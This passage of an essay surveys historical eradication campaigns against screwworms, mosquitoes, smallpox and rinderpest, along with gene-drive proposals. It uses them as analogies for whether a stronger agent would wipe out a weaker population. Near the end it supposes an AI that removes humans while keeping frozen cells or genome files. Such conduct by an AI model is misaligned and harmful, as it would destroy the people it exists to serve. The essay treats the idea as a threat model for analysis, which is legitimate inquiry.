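Cases were rising in Panama before the breakout. The barrier zone had 621 confirmed cases in 2022, the most since 2006. The Panama factory raised its output from 20 million to 24 million flies a week, and monthly cases fell by 30% between August and September, but the improvement did not last. Brahman Journal's *New World Screwworm Facts* puts the national total for 2023 at more than 6,500, compared with an earlier average of 25 a year. Panama declared a national emergency in July 2023.

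No government has announced why the barrier broke down, but the Congressional Research Service has collected several suggestions. USDA points to the growth in Darién's cattle herd from about 64,000 in 2006 to 133,000 in 2022, farmers who did not know how to care for wounds, and a shortage of good materials for breeding sterile flies. More untreated wounds let each fertile female leave more offspring, which in Knipling's model raises R and lowers the threshold at which the wild population escapes control. A 20% increase in releases may not have made up for twice as many cattle.

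Some researchers suspect a problem with the sterile flies. A strain bred in a factory for many generations can lose genetic diversity and adapt to factory life, and its males may compete poorly with wild ones for mates. If they win only half as many matings as wild males would, releasing 20 million of them has the same effect as releasing 10 million fully competitive males. Some entomologists suspected the same problem in the 1972 outbreak. However, flies from the Panama plant cleared the Florida Keys of screwworm in 2017, so any serious decline must have come later or mattered less against a small outbreak.

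Saltman (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US*, blames organised crime. Smugglers move cattle north through Central America without inspection, and an infested animal can travel as far in a day as flies would in weeks. Jeremy Radachowsky, an ecologist at the Wildlife Conservation Society, had warned for years that the fly would return. Smuggling is a good explanation for the speed of the spread, but a weaker one for the record number of cases inside the barrier zone in 2022, before the fly had spread beyond it.

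These causes could easily have worked together, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. The barrier also had little spare capacity. The older factory in Mexico, which had several times the capacity of the one in Panama, had closed. Since 2012 USDA had spent about $20 million a year of its regular budget on the barrier, down from $28 million in a period when it was paying for two factories part of the time. Twenty million dollars is about 1.5% of the estimated annual savings from keeping the fly out. The programme had been so successful for so long that hardly anyone saw a reason to pay for more sterile flies than it needed that year.

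The wild fly may have crossed the barrier without changing at all, since most of the suggested causes of the barrier's failure concern what people did or neglected. People had left a population alone in South America, and it was able to spread when they became careless. But screwworms have adapted to insecticides, as Brennan-Marquez expects victims to do, and *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* mentions resistance to two major classes.

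### The spread north

The fly moved through Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala, and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. By January 2026 it was in Tamaulipas, Mexico, which borders southern Texas, according to a CDC (2026) alert for doctors. On 3 June 2026 USDA confirmed a case in a calf in Zavala County, Texas.

By late October, Mexico and the Central American countries had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, according to CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak*. Nobody is known to have caught screwworm in the United States during this outbreak, though one traveller brought it back from El Salvador in August 2025.

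The governments sometimes cooperated poorly. In April 2025 the American agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, complained that Mexico was restricting the aircraft that dropped sterile flies and charging import duties on the flies. Her Mexican counterpart replied that the American contractor had only just met Mexico's legal requirements for operating there.

The United States also closed its border to Mexican cattle in November 2024, then reopened and closed it again in 2025. The closures were expensive because Mexico had been supplying about 1.25 million animals a year. Many ranchers wanted the border shut to keep the fly out, while feedlots and meat processors wanted the cattle. USDA began reopening it again in August 2026, and by the end of November it had opened four ports in Arizona and New Mexico but none in Texas. Charles (2026) reports in *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying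 Surge* that some ranchers wanted imports stopped again because Mexico still had more than 1,500 active cases, and that USDA refused.

### Where the fly stands in December 2026

The outbreak in the United States grew slowly at first, and USDA had confirmed 45 cases by 10 August. Peng and Rosenthal (2026), in *Deadly Screwworm Spreads Fast With Milder Weather Fueling Resurgence*, explain that this was mostly luck. Screwworms like warmth, but they move and breed less above 100°F (38°C), and temperatures in Texas and New Mexico exceeded that in July and August. Milder autumn weather suited them much better. The fly reached Arizona in October, and on 6 November Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, reported 116 cases, nearly 55% more than a week earlier.

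By 4 December the total was 218 animals, with 163 in Texas, 46 in New Mexico and nine in Arizona. These figures come from Texas Business Brief's *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas, Raising Concerns for Ranchers* (2026), which cites another outlet's count of USDA data. Texas had 13, 24 and then 37 new cases in three consecutive weeks. Ranchers in all or part of 50 Texas counties generally need an inspection and a treatment certificate before moving animals out.

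This is still tiny compared with the 95,000 cases in 1972. Cold weather may slow the fly again, since it becomes sluggish below 59°F (15°C). But confirmed cases include only those that somebody noticed, and few people inspect wild deer for wounds. A steady rise in one state also suggests that the flies are breeding there, not just arriving from Mexico.

#### The shortage of sterile flies

The old method still appears to be the main hope, but Davies (2026) reports in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of flies is hampering the response. The Panama factory makes about 100 million flies a week. A second factory, which Mexico converted from a fruit fly plant at Metapa in Chiapas with $31 million from USDA, opened on 27 June 2026 and should eventually add another 100 million a week. Christensen reports in *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* that the two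 factories had supplied a billion flies for release in Texas by September.

At the density used in Central America in the 1990s, 200 million flies a week would cover about 200,000 square kilometres. Texas alone is more than three times that size, and the fly now also lives in Mexico and every country between there and Panama. Releases in Nicaragua alone once used 120 million flies a week. For now, the authorities have to choose where to release flies, and USDA gives priority to protecting the United States.

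A third factory is under construction at Moore Air Base in Edinburg, Texas. In August, Douglas (2026), in *US farm agency says Texas sterile fly facility to open*, reported that it would open in the spring of 2027, ahead of schedule, and the current target is April. USDA started hiring for more than 200 jobs there in November (Rains, 2026, *USDA begins hiring for new Texas fly-breeding facility*). The plant will at first make up to 100 million flies a week, and USDA expects it to reach 300 million by late 2028. The three factories would then make about 500 million a week in total, close to what the old Mexican plant could produce alone.

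USDA has also developed a strain that yields only males, which it says will double the useful supply. Other researchers are working on gene drives for the screwworm, but these are still experimental.

Between late 2023 and May 2026, USDA committed about $1 billion in emergency money to the outbreak, including $726 million to build the Texas factory. The same sum would have paid for the Panama barrier for 50 years at the old rate. Some of the money is buying lasting capacity, but the partners now have to clear Central America and Mexico a second time before they can restore the barrier at Darién.

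They do not seem to have considered giving up. The cost has not led USDA to accept the fly as a normal part of ranching, the way officials outside Alberta once accepted rats. USDA has usually waited for 12 months without a detection before calling an area officially free. Under that rule, the United States cannot be declared free of screwworm again before December 2027.

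## Disease mosquitoes in the Americas: one campaign that held and one that was undone

Governments removed the screwworm mainly to protect livestock. Mosquitoes that carry malaria, yellow fever and dengue kill people, so the motive for eradicating them is stronger. Two of the largest attempts began in Brazil in the 1930s, and Fred Soper, an American doctor at the Rockefeller Foundation, helped lead both. One removed a newly arrived malaria mosquito from the north-east of the country in under two years, and the mosquito has never re-established itself there. The other grew into a campaign across the Americas and cleared 21 countries and territories of the mosquito that carries yellow fever and dengue, but that mosquito has since returned to nearly all of them.

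### An African mosquito in Natal

In March 1930 Raymond Shannon, an entomologist with the Rockefeller Foundation, found larvae of the African mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* near the port of Natal. It had probably crossed from Senegal on a fast French mail ship or seaplane. Brazil already had malaria, but this mosquito spread it much faster than the native species.

Soper (1966), in *Paris Green in the Eradication of Anopheles gambiae*, recalls that the mosquitoes at first bred in less than one square kilometre. When he visited 40 houses in Natal that April, he found somebody ill in nearly every one, and in some families nobody was well enough to fetch food. Opening a dike to let seawater onto the tidal flat where the mosquitoes bred might have ended the invasion, but the state governor refused. The federal government did not want to press him in an election year, and Soper's superior in New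 York advised leaving the problem to the Brazilians.

After a worse outbreak in 1931, Soper's yellow fever service treated the area with paris green, an arsenic compound that kills larvae, and the mosquito disappeared from Natal. By then it had reached a town 180 kilometres away, and Soper decided that eradication was no longer possible. He later said that because of this pessimism, the success in Natal went unnoticed and was not repeated inland. Drought then kept the mosquitoes scarce for two years, and people stopped asking for action.

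In 1937 the mosquitoes reached the wetter valleys of the neighbouring state of Ceará, and the rains of 1938 brought a catastrophic epidemic. Griffing, Tauil and colleagues (2015), in *A historical perspective on malaria control in Brazil*, report that a tenth of the people in the Jaguaribe valley died. They give conflicting totals for the region, one of 150,000 cases and 14,000 deaths in eight months and another of about 40,000 cases and more than 20,000 deaths. The second would mean half of those infected died, which is hard to believe even if many were also starving. Officials feared that the mosquito would spread to the Amazon and the Panama Canal.

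### Soper's organisation

In November 1938 Soper toured the infested valleys with Shannon and several Brazilian doctors. At the upper edge of the infestation on one river, they found 11 larvae in three small pools, all about the same age, and one adult female in a nearby house. Shannon concluded that a single pregnant female had started the colony. Soper reported this to his superior in *Letter from Dr. Soper to Dr. Sawyer* (1938), where he also asked for money. He did not know whether eradication was possible, but thought the work would prevent enough malaria to justify the expense either way.

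Soper insisted that the new organisation deal only with this mosquito, since otherwise every district with ordinary malaria would demand its help. He also did not want it to be responsible for treating the sick. President Getúlio Vargas created the Malaria Service of the Northeast by decree in January 1939. Its key staff came from the yellow fever service, which had spent years searching for mosquitoes under strict discipline. In 1931 the yellow fever service's rules had differed from state to state, but by 1938 a national regulation gave it legal authority over mosquito breeding places.

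The malaria service had about 2,000 staff by July 1939, and Griffing and colleagues report that 4,000 guards and 70 doctors worked under Soper. *Eradication of Anopheles gambiae from Brazil* (Killeen, Fillinger and colleagues, 2002) gives the area cleared as 54,000 square kilometres, about 50 times the area that helicopters baited on South Georgia.

The Brazilian government contributed $500,000 in 1939, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid $100,000 that year and $230,000 in 1940. The Foundation had offered to pay a fifth of the costs in return for direct control. If its 1940 payment was a fifth of that year's total, the two years together cost about $1.75 million, or 32 cents a hectare. That is seven or eight dollars in today's money, slightly less than the $9 a hectare it cost to remove goats from Isabela. Much of the land was dry scrub with no water to treat, which helps explain the low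 cost.

### How the service cleared the north-east

Standard malaria control methods failed in the first weeks. Soper's staff had also bought thousands of sacks for carrying paris green mixed with dust, but hadn't worked out where the dust would come from or how to get it to remote pools. Then a malaria specialist named Barber showed them that an inspector could mix the poison with soil or sand on the spot and throw it in by hand, a method he had published in 1921 but nobody had thought to use. From June 1939 an inspector needed only a pail, a measuring spoon, some paris green and a hammock, and could work on foot for days without new supplies.

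The service mapped the whole area from the air so that inspectors would not miss any water. Staff sprayed insecticide inside houses and tried to keep a ten-mile-wide belt around the infested land free of breeding mosquitoes. Workers at road posts fumigated cars leaving the area, and other teams treated trains, boats and aircraft. Mosquitoes got past this barrier at least twice, once in a car that took a back road and once on a fishing boat that went up the coast.

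The mosquito's habits made it easy to attack. It bred in shallow, sunlit pools that inspectors could see because no vegetation hid them, and it rested in houses, where they could spray it. The long dry season left few pools to treat. As the infested area shrank, Soper moved workers inward from the cleared edges, so the last infested areas had many more inspectors per square kilometre than the first.

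Evandro Chagas, a Brazilian scientist, ran experimental sites inside the infested area and wanted to leave one untreated for the time being so that he could study how the mosquitoes behaved. This was a good reason to keep some mosquitoes, but they flew out into surrounding land that he did not control and that the malaria service was trying to clear. After months of quarrels, he began handing over his sites in June 1940.

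The service treated 30,000 malaria patients in January 1940 and 400 in September. Inspectors found the last larvae on 14 November 1940 and kept searching for 18 months. In 1943 live *gambiae* arrived on aircraft from Africa, and some reached houses near Natal's airport, but they did not establish themselves. Brazil's success has lasted 86 years, although it has depended partly on treating aircraft and on luck. Soper wrote in 1966 that the country was as open to invasion as ever.

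Egypt repeated the campaign after the mosquito came down the Nile from Sudan in 1942. King Farouk told Soper that a royal commission had put the deaths at 130,000 in two years. The British and the Egyptians at first rejected Soper's advice, so he left them the manual from Brazil and the manuscript of a history he had written with Bruce Wilson. Egypt began using paris green in earnest in July 1944, and seven months later its last *gambiae* was gone. The mosquito had lived in a narrow strip of irrigated land with desert on both sides.

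### Was it an easy target?

In the 1930s entomologists did not know that *Anopheles gambiae* was several species that look alike. In *Historical analysis of a near disaster*, Parmakelis, Russello and colleagues (2008) tested DNA from museum specimens collected in Brazil during the invasion and identified them as *Anopheles arabiensis*, one of these species, which is adapted to dry country. It might never have spread through the wet Amazon, so Soper and others probably overestimated the danger to the rest of the continent.

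Bart Knols, a mosquito specialist, wants to repeat Brazil's campaign, this time against an Asian malaria mosquito now spreading in Africa. He has often heard the objection that Brazil was a special case. In *Tackling the unfolding Anopheles stephensi crisis in Africa*, Knols (2025) writes that critics say the African mosquito was struggling in Brazil's dry north-east and would be far harder to remove from its native range. They also point to Sardinia, where a campaign failed to eradicate a native malaria mosquito.

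The DNA result weakens part of this objection, because a mosquito adapted to dry country was probably well suited to north-eastern Brazil. Killeen and colleagues also call most of the land cleared of the mosquito ideal habitat. But the critics are right that conditions were unusually good for eradication. A population can thrive in the wet season and still be vulnerable every year when its pools dry up, and an ocean separated this one from any others of its kind.

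### The campaign against Aedes aegypti

*Aedes aegypti* had lived in the Americas for centuries. It breeds in water tanks, flowerpots, tyres and almost anything else around a house that holds water. Its eggs can survive for months after the container dries out, so people unknowingly carry them from place to place.

Early yellow fever campaigns tried only to reduce the share of houses with the mosquito to below 5%, which was low enough to stop the disease from spreading in a city. This controlled the mosquito without eradicating it, so the work had to continue. After a successful campaign in Rio de Janeiro, the authorities lost interest, and yellow fever returned in 1928. A few years later, doctors learned that wild animals in the forests also carried the virus. People could not remove it there, so the safest course seemed to be eradicating the mosquito that spread it in towns.

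Soper's service began by clearing port cities in 1932 and 1933, then moved into the suburbs, smaller towns and the countryside. In October 1947 the governing council of what is now the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) adopted Brazil's proposal to eradicate the mosquito from the whole hemisphere. The resolution was about yellow fever and did not mention dengue. Soper became head of PAHO's executive office that year.

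PAHO's report *The feasibility of eradicating Aedes aegypti in the Americas* (1997) defines eradication as removing all eggs, larvae, pupae and adults from every container on every property in every infested area. Inspectors went from house to house looking for water and sprayed the insecticide DDT in and around all the breeding places. The national programmes had military-style discipline and were largely independent of the ordinary health services.

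By 1958 PAHO had declared 11 countries and territories free of the mosquito, including Brazil. According to its later report, 18 mainland countries and several Caribbean islands were free of it by 1962. Knols puts the cleared area at about 11 million square kilometres, roughly 200 times the area of Soper's malaria campaign. Only three more countries or territories eliminated the mosquito after 1962.

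#### The United States joins late

The United States had voted for the campaign in 1947 but did nothing at home for a decade. *The "Good Neighbor Policy for yellow fever"* (Magalhães and Maio, 2022) explains that American officials considered eradication unnecessary and impossible. The country had seen no yellow fever for decades, it had a good vaccine, and its forests did not harbour the virus. In 1956 Mexico asked for a joint campaign along the border. The American surgeon general avoided the question, and Mexico suspended its programme for two years because it saw no point in clearing land that mosquitoes could re-enter from Texas.

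The Cuban Revolution did more than yellow fever to change American policy. The United States wanted better relations with Latin America, and in 1962 it promised to join the campaign. The House spending committee first rejected a request for $5 million, then approved $2.8 million. In September 1963, when PAHO certified Mexico as free of the mosquito, Mexico's health secretary gave the U.S. surgeon general two specimens set in plastic, which he said were the last in Mexico. That month Mexico found the mosquito again along the American border.

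Work in the United States finally started in 1964 and at its height covered an area with about 40 million people and 19 million homes. Inspectors stayed out of the homes because Americans objected to letting them in. The campaign therefore did not put every breeding animal at risk, which Bomford and O'Brien treat as essential. Most of the staff did not expect to succeed, and three experts whom PAHO sent to review the programme in 1968 found no firm evidence that it had cleared any major area.

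The Nixon administration cancelled the money for 1969, and the programme closed after spending $54 million. David Sencer, who ran the federal disease agency responsible for it, argued that eradication was not possible at a reasonable cost. Opposition to DDT was growing too. Countries in the Americas spent about $104 million on controlling dengue in 1995. Adjusted for inflation, the whole US eradication attempt cost a little more than two years of that spending.

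#### How the mosquito came back

By the mid-1960s French Guiana, British Guiana, El Salvador and Colombia all had the mosquito again. Brazil found it in the northern port of Belém in 1967, nine years after being certified free of it. By 1969 it was back in Panama and Honduras too.

Many Latin American officials blamed the United States, and Knols thinks the campaign would probably have succeeded if Nixon had not ended the US programme. That seems too optimistic, because eradicating the mosquitoes in Texas and Florida would have left other populations in place. US mosquitoes were an obvious danger to Mexico, but PAHO also traces reinfestation to Cuba, Venezuela and several Caribbean countries. Some islands had suspended their programmes or never started one, and the mosquitoes in Trinidad, and later in Puerto Rico, had become resistant to DDT and other insecticides.

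This is another example of the adaptation that Brennan-Marquez expects. The malaria mosquito in Brazil had much less time to adapt, because the main attack lasted only about 18 months.

Once yellow fever was gone from their cities, governments in the cleared countries also lost interest in a mosquito that no longer seemed harmful, much as the long absence of screwworms left little reason to pay for a stronger barrier. Inspections became rarer, and small infestations grew before anyone noticed them. Centralised control, which had helped clear the mosquito, now slowed the response to its return. Meanwhile, wages and materials cost more, cities were growing faster than their water and rubbish services, and more travel meant more chances for eggs to arrive.

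PAHO effectively gave up its eradication policy in 1985. By 1996 every country in the Americas had the mosquito except Canada, Chile and Uruguay. The territory of Bermuda was also free of it. A task force that year considered trying again, and eight of its 12 members thought it feasible to draft a plan. But most governments now wanted decentralised programmes, and no country had ever eradicated the mosquito with one. In a survey of 28 countries, only Cuba said it had enough money. Brazil drew up a national eradication plan, but a few years later it changed the goal from eradication to control.

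### Why one result lasted

The malaria mosquito had been in Brazil for less than nine years when the main campaign began, and it occupied one region. Once it was gone, new ones had to cross the Atlantic on a ship or plane. *Aedes aegypti* had spread through most of the hemisphere long before 1947, and land borders or busy ports connected each cleared country to others that still had the mosquito.

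Soper could also send his inspectors anywhere in the infested part of Brazil. PAHO could only ask governments to act, and one country's failure could undo the work of the others. If 30 countries and territories each had an independent 90% chance of eliminating the mosquito, the probability that all of them would succeed would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Their chances weren't really independent, since they could help or discourage one another. They also had to keep the mosquito out every year afterwards.

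The difference in motive also mattered. Malaria was killing people in the country that had to pay for the campaign at the time, whereas the United States was supposed to spend tens of millions of dollars mainly to protect its neighbours from a disease it did not have. Goats survived in parts of the Galápagos where some people wanted them, but *Aedes aegypti* survived in the United States even though hardly anyone wanted it, because the government did not care enough about removing it. That indifference also helped the mosquito survive in other countries. A weaker population living among several powerful agents may therefore survive if just one of them does not bother to help remove it, provided that the others cannot remove it from that agent's territory themselves.

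### Dengue now, and a mosquito that people release

The campaign had suppressed dengue along with yellow fever, and both became a danger again when the mosquito returned. Dengue has been far more common. Countries in the Americas reported about 274,000 cases in 1995 and more than 13 million in 2024, the worst year on record, when more than 8,000 people died of it. They reported roughly four million cases in 2025. The end of the eradication campaign is only part of the cause, because better reporting accounts for some of the increase, and larger cities and a warmer climate have probably added to it.

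Most national programmes now try to control the mosquito and limit the disease. They still remove standing water and spray insecticide. Brazil also approved a single-dose dengue vaccine of its own in November 2025. Several countries are releasing mosquitoes that carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium found in about half of all insect species but not naturally in *Aedes aegypti*. Researchers transferred it from fruit flies and found that it made the mosquitoes much less able to transmit dengue.

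Females pass *Wolbachia* to their offspring. If a male that carries it mates with a female that does not, her eggs fail to hatch, while a female that carries it can breed with any male. The more common *Wolbachia* becomes, the greater this advantage. Let p be the share of mosquitoes that carry it, and let c be the fraction by which it reduces the number of offspring a female has. If mating is random and every mother passes the bacterium on, the share in the next generation is

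p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)²]

This is larger than p whenever p is greater than c. If c is 20%, a release that raises the share to 40% leads to a share of about 98% after five generations, but one that raises it only to 10% dies out. Real populations change more slowly because generations overlap and wild mosquitoes keep arriving.

Sterile screwworms have to be released for as long as wild ones can arrive. Once *Wolbachia* is common in a mosquito population, it maintains itself, and a few ordinary females that fly in will mostly lay eggs that don't hatch. A city can therefore benefit even if its neighbours do nothing, which avoids much of the problem that ruined the older campaign.

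The best evidence is a randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, where dengue was 77% less common in the 12 districts that received the mosquitoes than in the 12 that did not. After the releases in Brazil, dengue fell by about 69% in Niterói but by only about 38% in neighbouring Rio de Janeiro, probably because the bacterium reached about a third of the mosquitoes there. Brazil is expanding its use of the method anyway, and in 2025 it opened a factory in Curitiba that can produce 100 million mosquito eggs a week.

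This is the best support so far for Brennan-Marquez's claim that greater capability also makes it easier to live alongside a weaker population. People objected mainly to dengue, so once they could prevent much of it without killing off the mosquitoes, many stopped trying to eradicate the mosquitoes. The mosquitoes survive in an altered form that suits people better.

The same bacterium can also be used to get rid of mosquitoes. Singapore releases only males that carry *Wolbachia*. These males have the same effect as sterile screwworms, and the releases have reduced *Aedes aegypti* by 80% to 90% in some neighbourhoods. As with screwworms, the releases have to continue.

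## Removing a species everywhere: smallpox, rinderpest and proposals for mosquitoes

The campaigns against rats, goats, screwworms and mosquitoes aimed to clear an island, a region or at most a continent. Human extinction would mean removal from the whole world, so attempts to eradicate a species everywhere are a closer comparison. People have succeeded twice, against the viruses that cause smallpox and rinderpest, a disease of cattle. They are now working on a method that might eradicate a mosquito species.

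### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it, and WHO's member states agreed the next year. They provided little money until 1967, when WHO began a more intensive campaign. Smallpox was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, and WHO declared it eradicated in May 1980.

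The intensive campaign cost about $300 million, and the countries that still had smallpox paid roughly two thirds of it. In the late 1960s the United States was spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from a disease that had not occurred there since 1949. Every country had to keep vaccinating as long as smallpox existed anywhere, so rich countries had a selfish reason to help. The American government never saw a comparable benefit in clearing *Aedes aegypti* from its territory.

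Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. The virus infected only humans, so it could not come back from an animal population. It caused an easily recognised rash, and patients rarely infected others before they were visibly ill. One dose of the vaccine protected people for years, and the freeze-dried form kept well in hot countries.

Suppose each patient would infect R₀ other people if nobody were immune, and that a share v of the population is immune. Each patient then infects R₀(1 − v) others, and the disease dies out if

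v > 1 − 1/R₀

Bomford and O'Brien give the same rule for culling animals, with killing in place of immunity. Estimates of R₀ for smallpox run from about 3.5 to 6, so between 71% and 83% of people had to be immune. For measles, which spreads much more easily, the share is above 90%.

Vaccinating four fifths of a large, poor country was hard, and in eastern Nigeria in late 1966 the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for everyone. His team instead searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreak stopped, and this became the standard method. As with goats, finding cases took more effort as they became rarer, and the campaign in India raised its rewards for reporting them. But smallpox patients were much easier to find than goats in lava tunnels, because their neighbours could see that they were ill.

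### Rinderpest

Rinderpest could kill most of the cattle in a herd within days. When it reached Africa in the late 1880s, it killed 80% to 90% of the cattle in many areas, and perhaps a third of Ethiopia's people died in the famine that followed.

Eradicating rinderpest took much longer than eradicating smallpox. Walter Plowright, a British vet working in Kenya, developed a cheap vaccine around 1960 that protected cattle for life. African governments used it in a joint campaign from 1962 to 1976 and cleared the disease from most of the continent. Then they cut back on vaccination, and the virus spread again across much of Africa from the few remaining pockets. A second effort succeeded partly because a new form of the vaccine lasted about a month without refrigeration, so herders could carry it on foot to places that vets did not reach. The last known outbreak was among wild buffalo in Kenya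 in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011. One common estimate puts the cost since 1945 at about $5 billion.

Rinderpest also infected wild animals, but the virus could not persist in them for long without cattle to reinfect them. Vaccinating cattle was therefore enough to eradicate it.

The smallpox and rinderpest viruses are an extreme case of the strong acting against the weak, because a virus cannot suffer or want anything and people had no reason to feel sympathy for it. The eradication campaigns are good evidence that people can remove a target from the whole world without a single government in charge, but no evidence about whether they would hesitate to do this to a creature they cared about.

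Unlike the smallpox and rinderpest viruses, the Guinea worm is an animal, a parasite up to a metre long that comes out through its victim's skin. A campaign that began in the 1980s has reduced human cases from about 3.5 million a year to 15 in 2024, mainly by getting people to filter their drinking water and keeping patients out of ponds. Infections in dogs have delayed eradication. Eradicating the worm would make the species extinct, and hardly anyone has objected to that.

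### Why people kept the viruses

Both viruses still exist in laboratories. After 1980, laboratories gave up or destroyed their smallpox samples until only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, now Russia. A WHO committee proposed destroying both collections by the end of 1993. WHO's member states later set a date of 30 June 1999, then postponed it, and in 2002 they allowed the two countries to keep the virus for further research. They have discussed destroying it many times since without agreeing on a new date.

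Those who want to destroy the stocks worry mostly about an escape. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had come from a laboratory in her building. Supporters of keeping the stocks say scientists need live virus to test drugs and vaccines in case smallpox returns. Destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone for good, because the virus could survive in forgotten samples or be rebuilt from synthetic DNA. In 2014, workers near Washington, DC, found vials from the 1950s in a storage room, and two contained live virus. Canadian scientists later built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by post, at a cost of about $100,000.

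The Soviet Union had another reason to keep the virus. It had proposed the eradication campaign and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, but it also secretly produced smallpox as a weapon.

Many laboratories also kept rinderpest after 2011. International agencies asked them to destroy their samples or move them to a few approved sites. The Pirbright Institute in Britain, which had one of the largest collections, recorded the genetic sequences of its samples and then destroyed the samples in 2019.

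People kept samples of both viruses because they might be useful, and none of the main arguments for keeping them was that the virus deserved to survive. Keeping the samples also did not return either virus to the wild. An AI that removed humans but stored some frozen cells or a file of human genomes might have the same motive, and hardly anyone would call that sparing humanity.

### How a gene drive could end a mosquito species

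A gene normally has a 50% chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that can raise this chance above 90%, according to the genetics blog GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). Most modern drives use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. When a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, CRISPR cuts the matching place on the chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the intact chromosome, including the drive. The cells that make the mosquito's eggs or sperm then have the drive on both chromosomes, so nearly all of its offspring inherit it.

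A gene drive can spread a gene even if the gene is harmful. Scientists can use a drive to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, which leaves the mosquitoes alive, or to shrink the population by making females sterile. The second kind, called a suppression drive, has to leave females with only one copy of the gene fertile, or it would disappear along with the first females that inherited it.

In 2018 Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out caged populations of the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*. The drive damaged a gene called doublesex, which guides sexual development. Females with two damaged copies developed partly as males, could not bite and laid no eggs, but males stayed fertile. The researchers set up two cages of 600 mosquitoes each and gave one copy of the drive to a quarter of the insects, all male. Every mosquito carried the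 drive after seven generations in one cage and 11 in the other, and both populations soon stopped producing eggs.

A simple model shows why the drive works. It starts with the same mix of mosquitoes and assumes that they mate at random, those with one copy of the drive pass it to 95% of their offspring, and only females with two copies are sterile.

| Generation | Mosquitoes that carry the drive | Females that are sterile |
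|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | 87% | 40% |
| 4 | 96% | 62% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 89% |

The real cages took longer, partly because females with one copy also had fewer young. In the model, the sterile share eventually settles near 95%. If each fertile female can leave R daughters and a share t of offspring inherits the drive, the population collapses when roughly

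R(1 − t) < 1

At t = 0.95, the drive would eliminate any population in which a fertile female leaves fewer than 20 daughters. In theory, a drive needs only one release because the mosquitoes spread it themselves, whereas sterile screwworms had to be released repeatedly. Reaching the last females would also cost nothing extra.

The main technical danger is resistance. A mutation might prevent CRISPR from cutting the gene but leave the gene working. Mosquitoes with that mutation would have far more offspring than the rest, and the population would recover. Kyrou's group chose a part of doublesex that hardly varies between mosquitoes, probably because most changes to it are harmful, and no such mutation spread in their cages. But the two cages held only about 11,000 mosquitoes in total over the experiment. If the mutation arises in one mosquito in ten million, it would probably never appear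 in an experiment that small, but about 100 mosquitoes would acquire it in each generation of a wild population of a billion. In 2021 the group reported that the drive had also eliminated populations in much larger cages, though these populations were still tiny compared with wild ones.

### The halt in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research group with money from the Gates Foundation, planned to work toward a gene drive in stages, starting with modified mosquitoes that had no drive. It released the first of these in Burkina Faso in 2019. For the next stage it bred males whose offspring are almost all male. The national biosafety and environment agencies approved a release in July 2025, and an ethics committee and the villages concerned also agreed, Target Malaria reported.

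On 11 August 2025 the team released about 16,000 of these males in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). A week later the authorities sealed the project's laboratories, according to APA News. On 22 August the research ministry halted the project and ordered its remaining mosquitoes destroyed. The authorities also sprayed insecticide in the village to kill the released males, and the halt disrupted similar plans in Uganda (Nakkazi 2025, *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*).

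A coalition of local groups had complained of ecological risks, ethical problems and a lack of openness, according to The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* (2025). The government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research, but Kupferschmidt reports that a disinformation campaign came before the raid. Even the project's opponents could hardly have been trying to save a species, because those 16,000 males could not have wiped one out. They carried no gene drive, so their modification would have faded away.

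### Plans and decisions in 2026

A Tanzanian project that began in 2009 is developing a gene drive that would stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria but leave them alive. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that the work was still at the laboratory stage in June 2026. Dickson Lwetoijera, one of the project's leaders, said that a release could be considered in five to seven years. The team has picked Ukerewe, an island in Lake Victoria, for the first trials, and colleagues are surveying its mosquitoes.

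International rules allow gene drive releases but encourage caution. In November 2018, the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on protecting nature, agreed that "research and analysis are needed" before anyone considers releasing a gene drive. IP-Watch (2018) called this a precautionary approach. The countries also allowed for case-by-case decisions, and in 2024 members of the treaty's biosafety protocol welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks.

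Countries discussed the subject again in 2026, at scientific talks in Nairobi that ended on 1 August. They accepted a draft plan on synthetic biology, the field that includes gene drives, as a good basis but disagreed about what to do next, according to Chauhan's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi*. The full conference in Yerevan ended on 31 October with new decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

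A week later PAHO published a plan to halve malaria in the Americas by 2030. In *The Mosquito Man Was Right*, Adalja (2026) complains that the plan does not mention gene drives, sterile mosquitoes or *Wolbachia*.

### Is it ever right to end a species on purpose?

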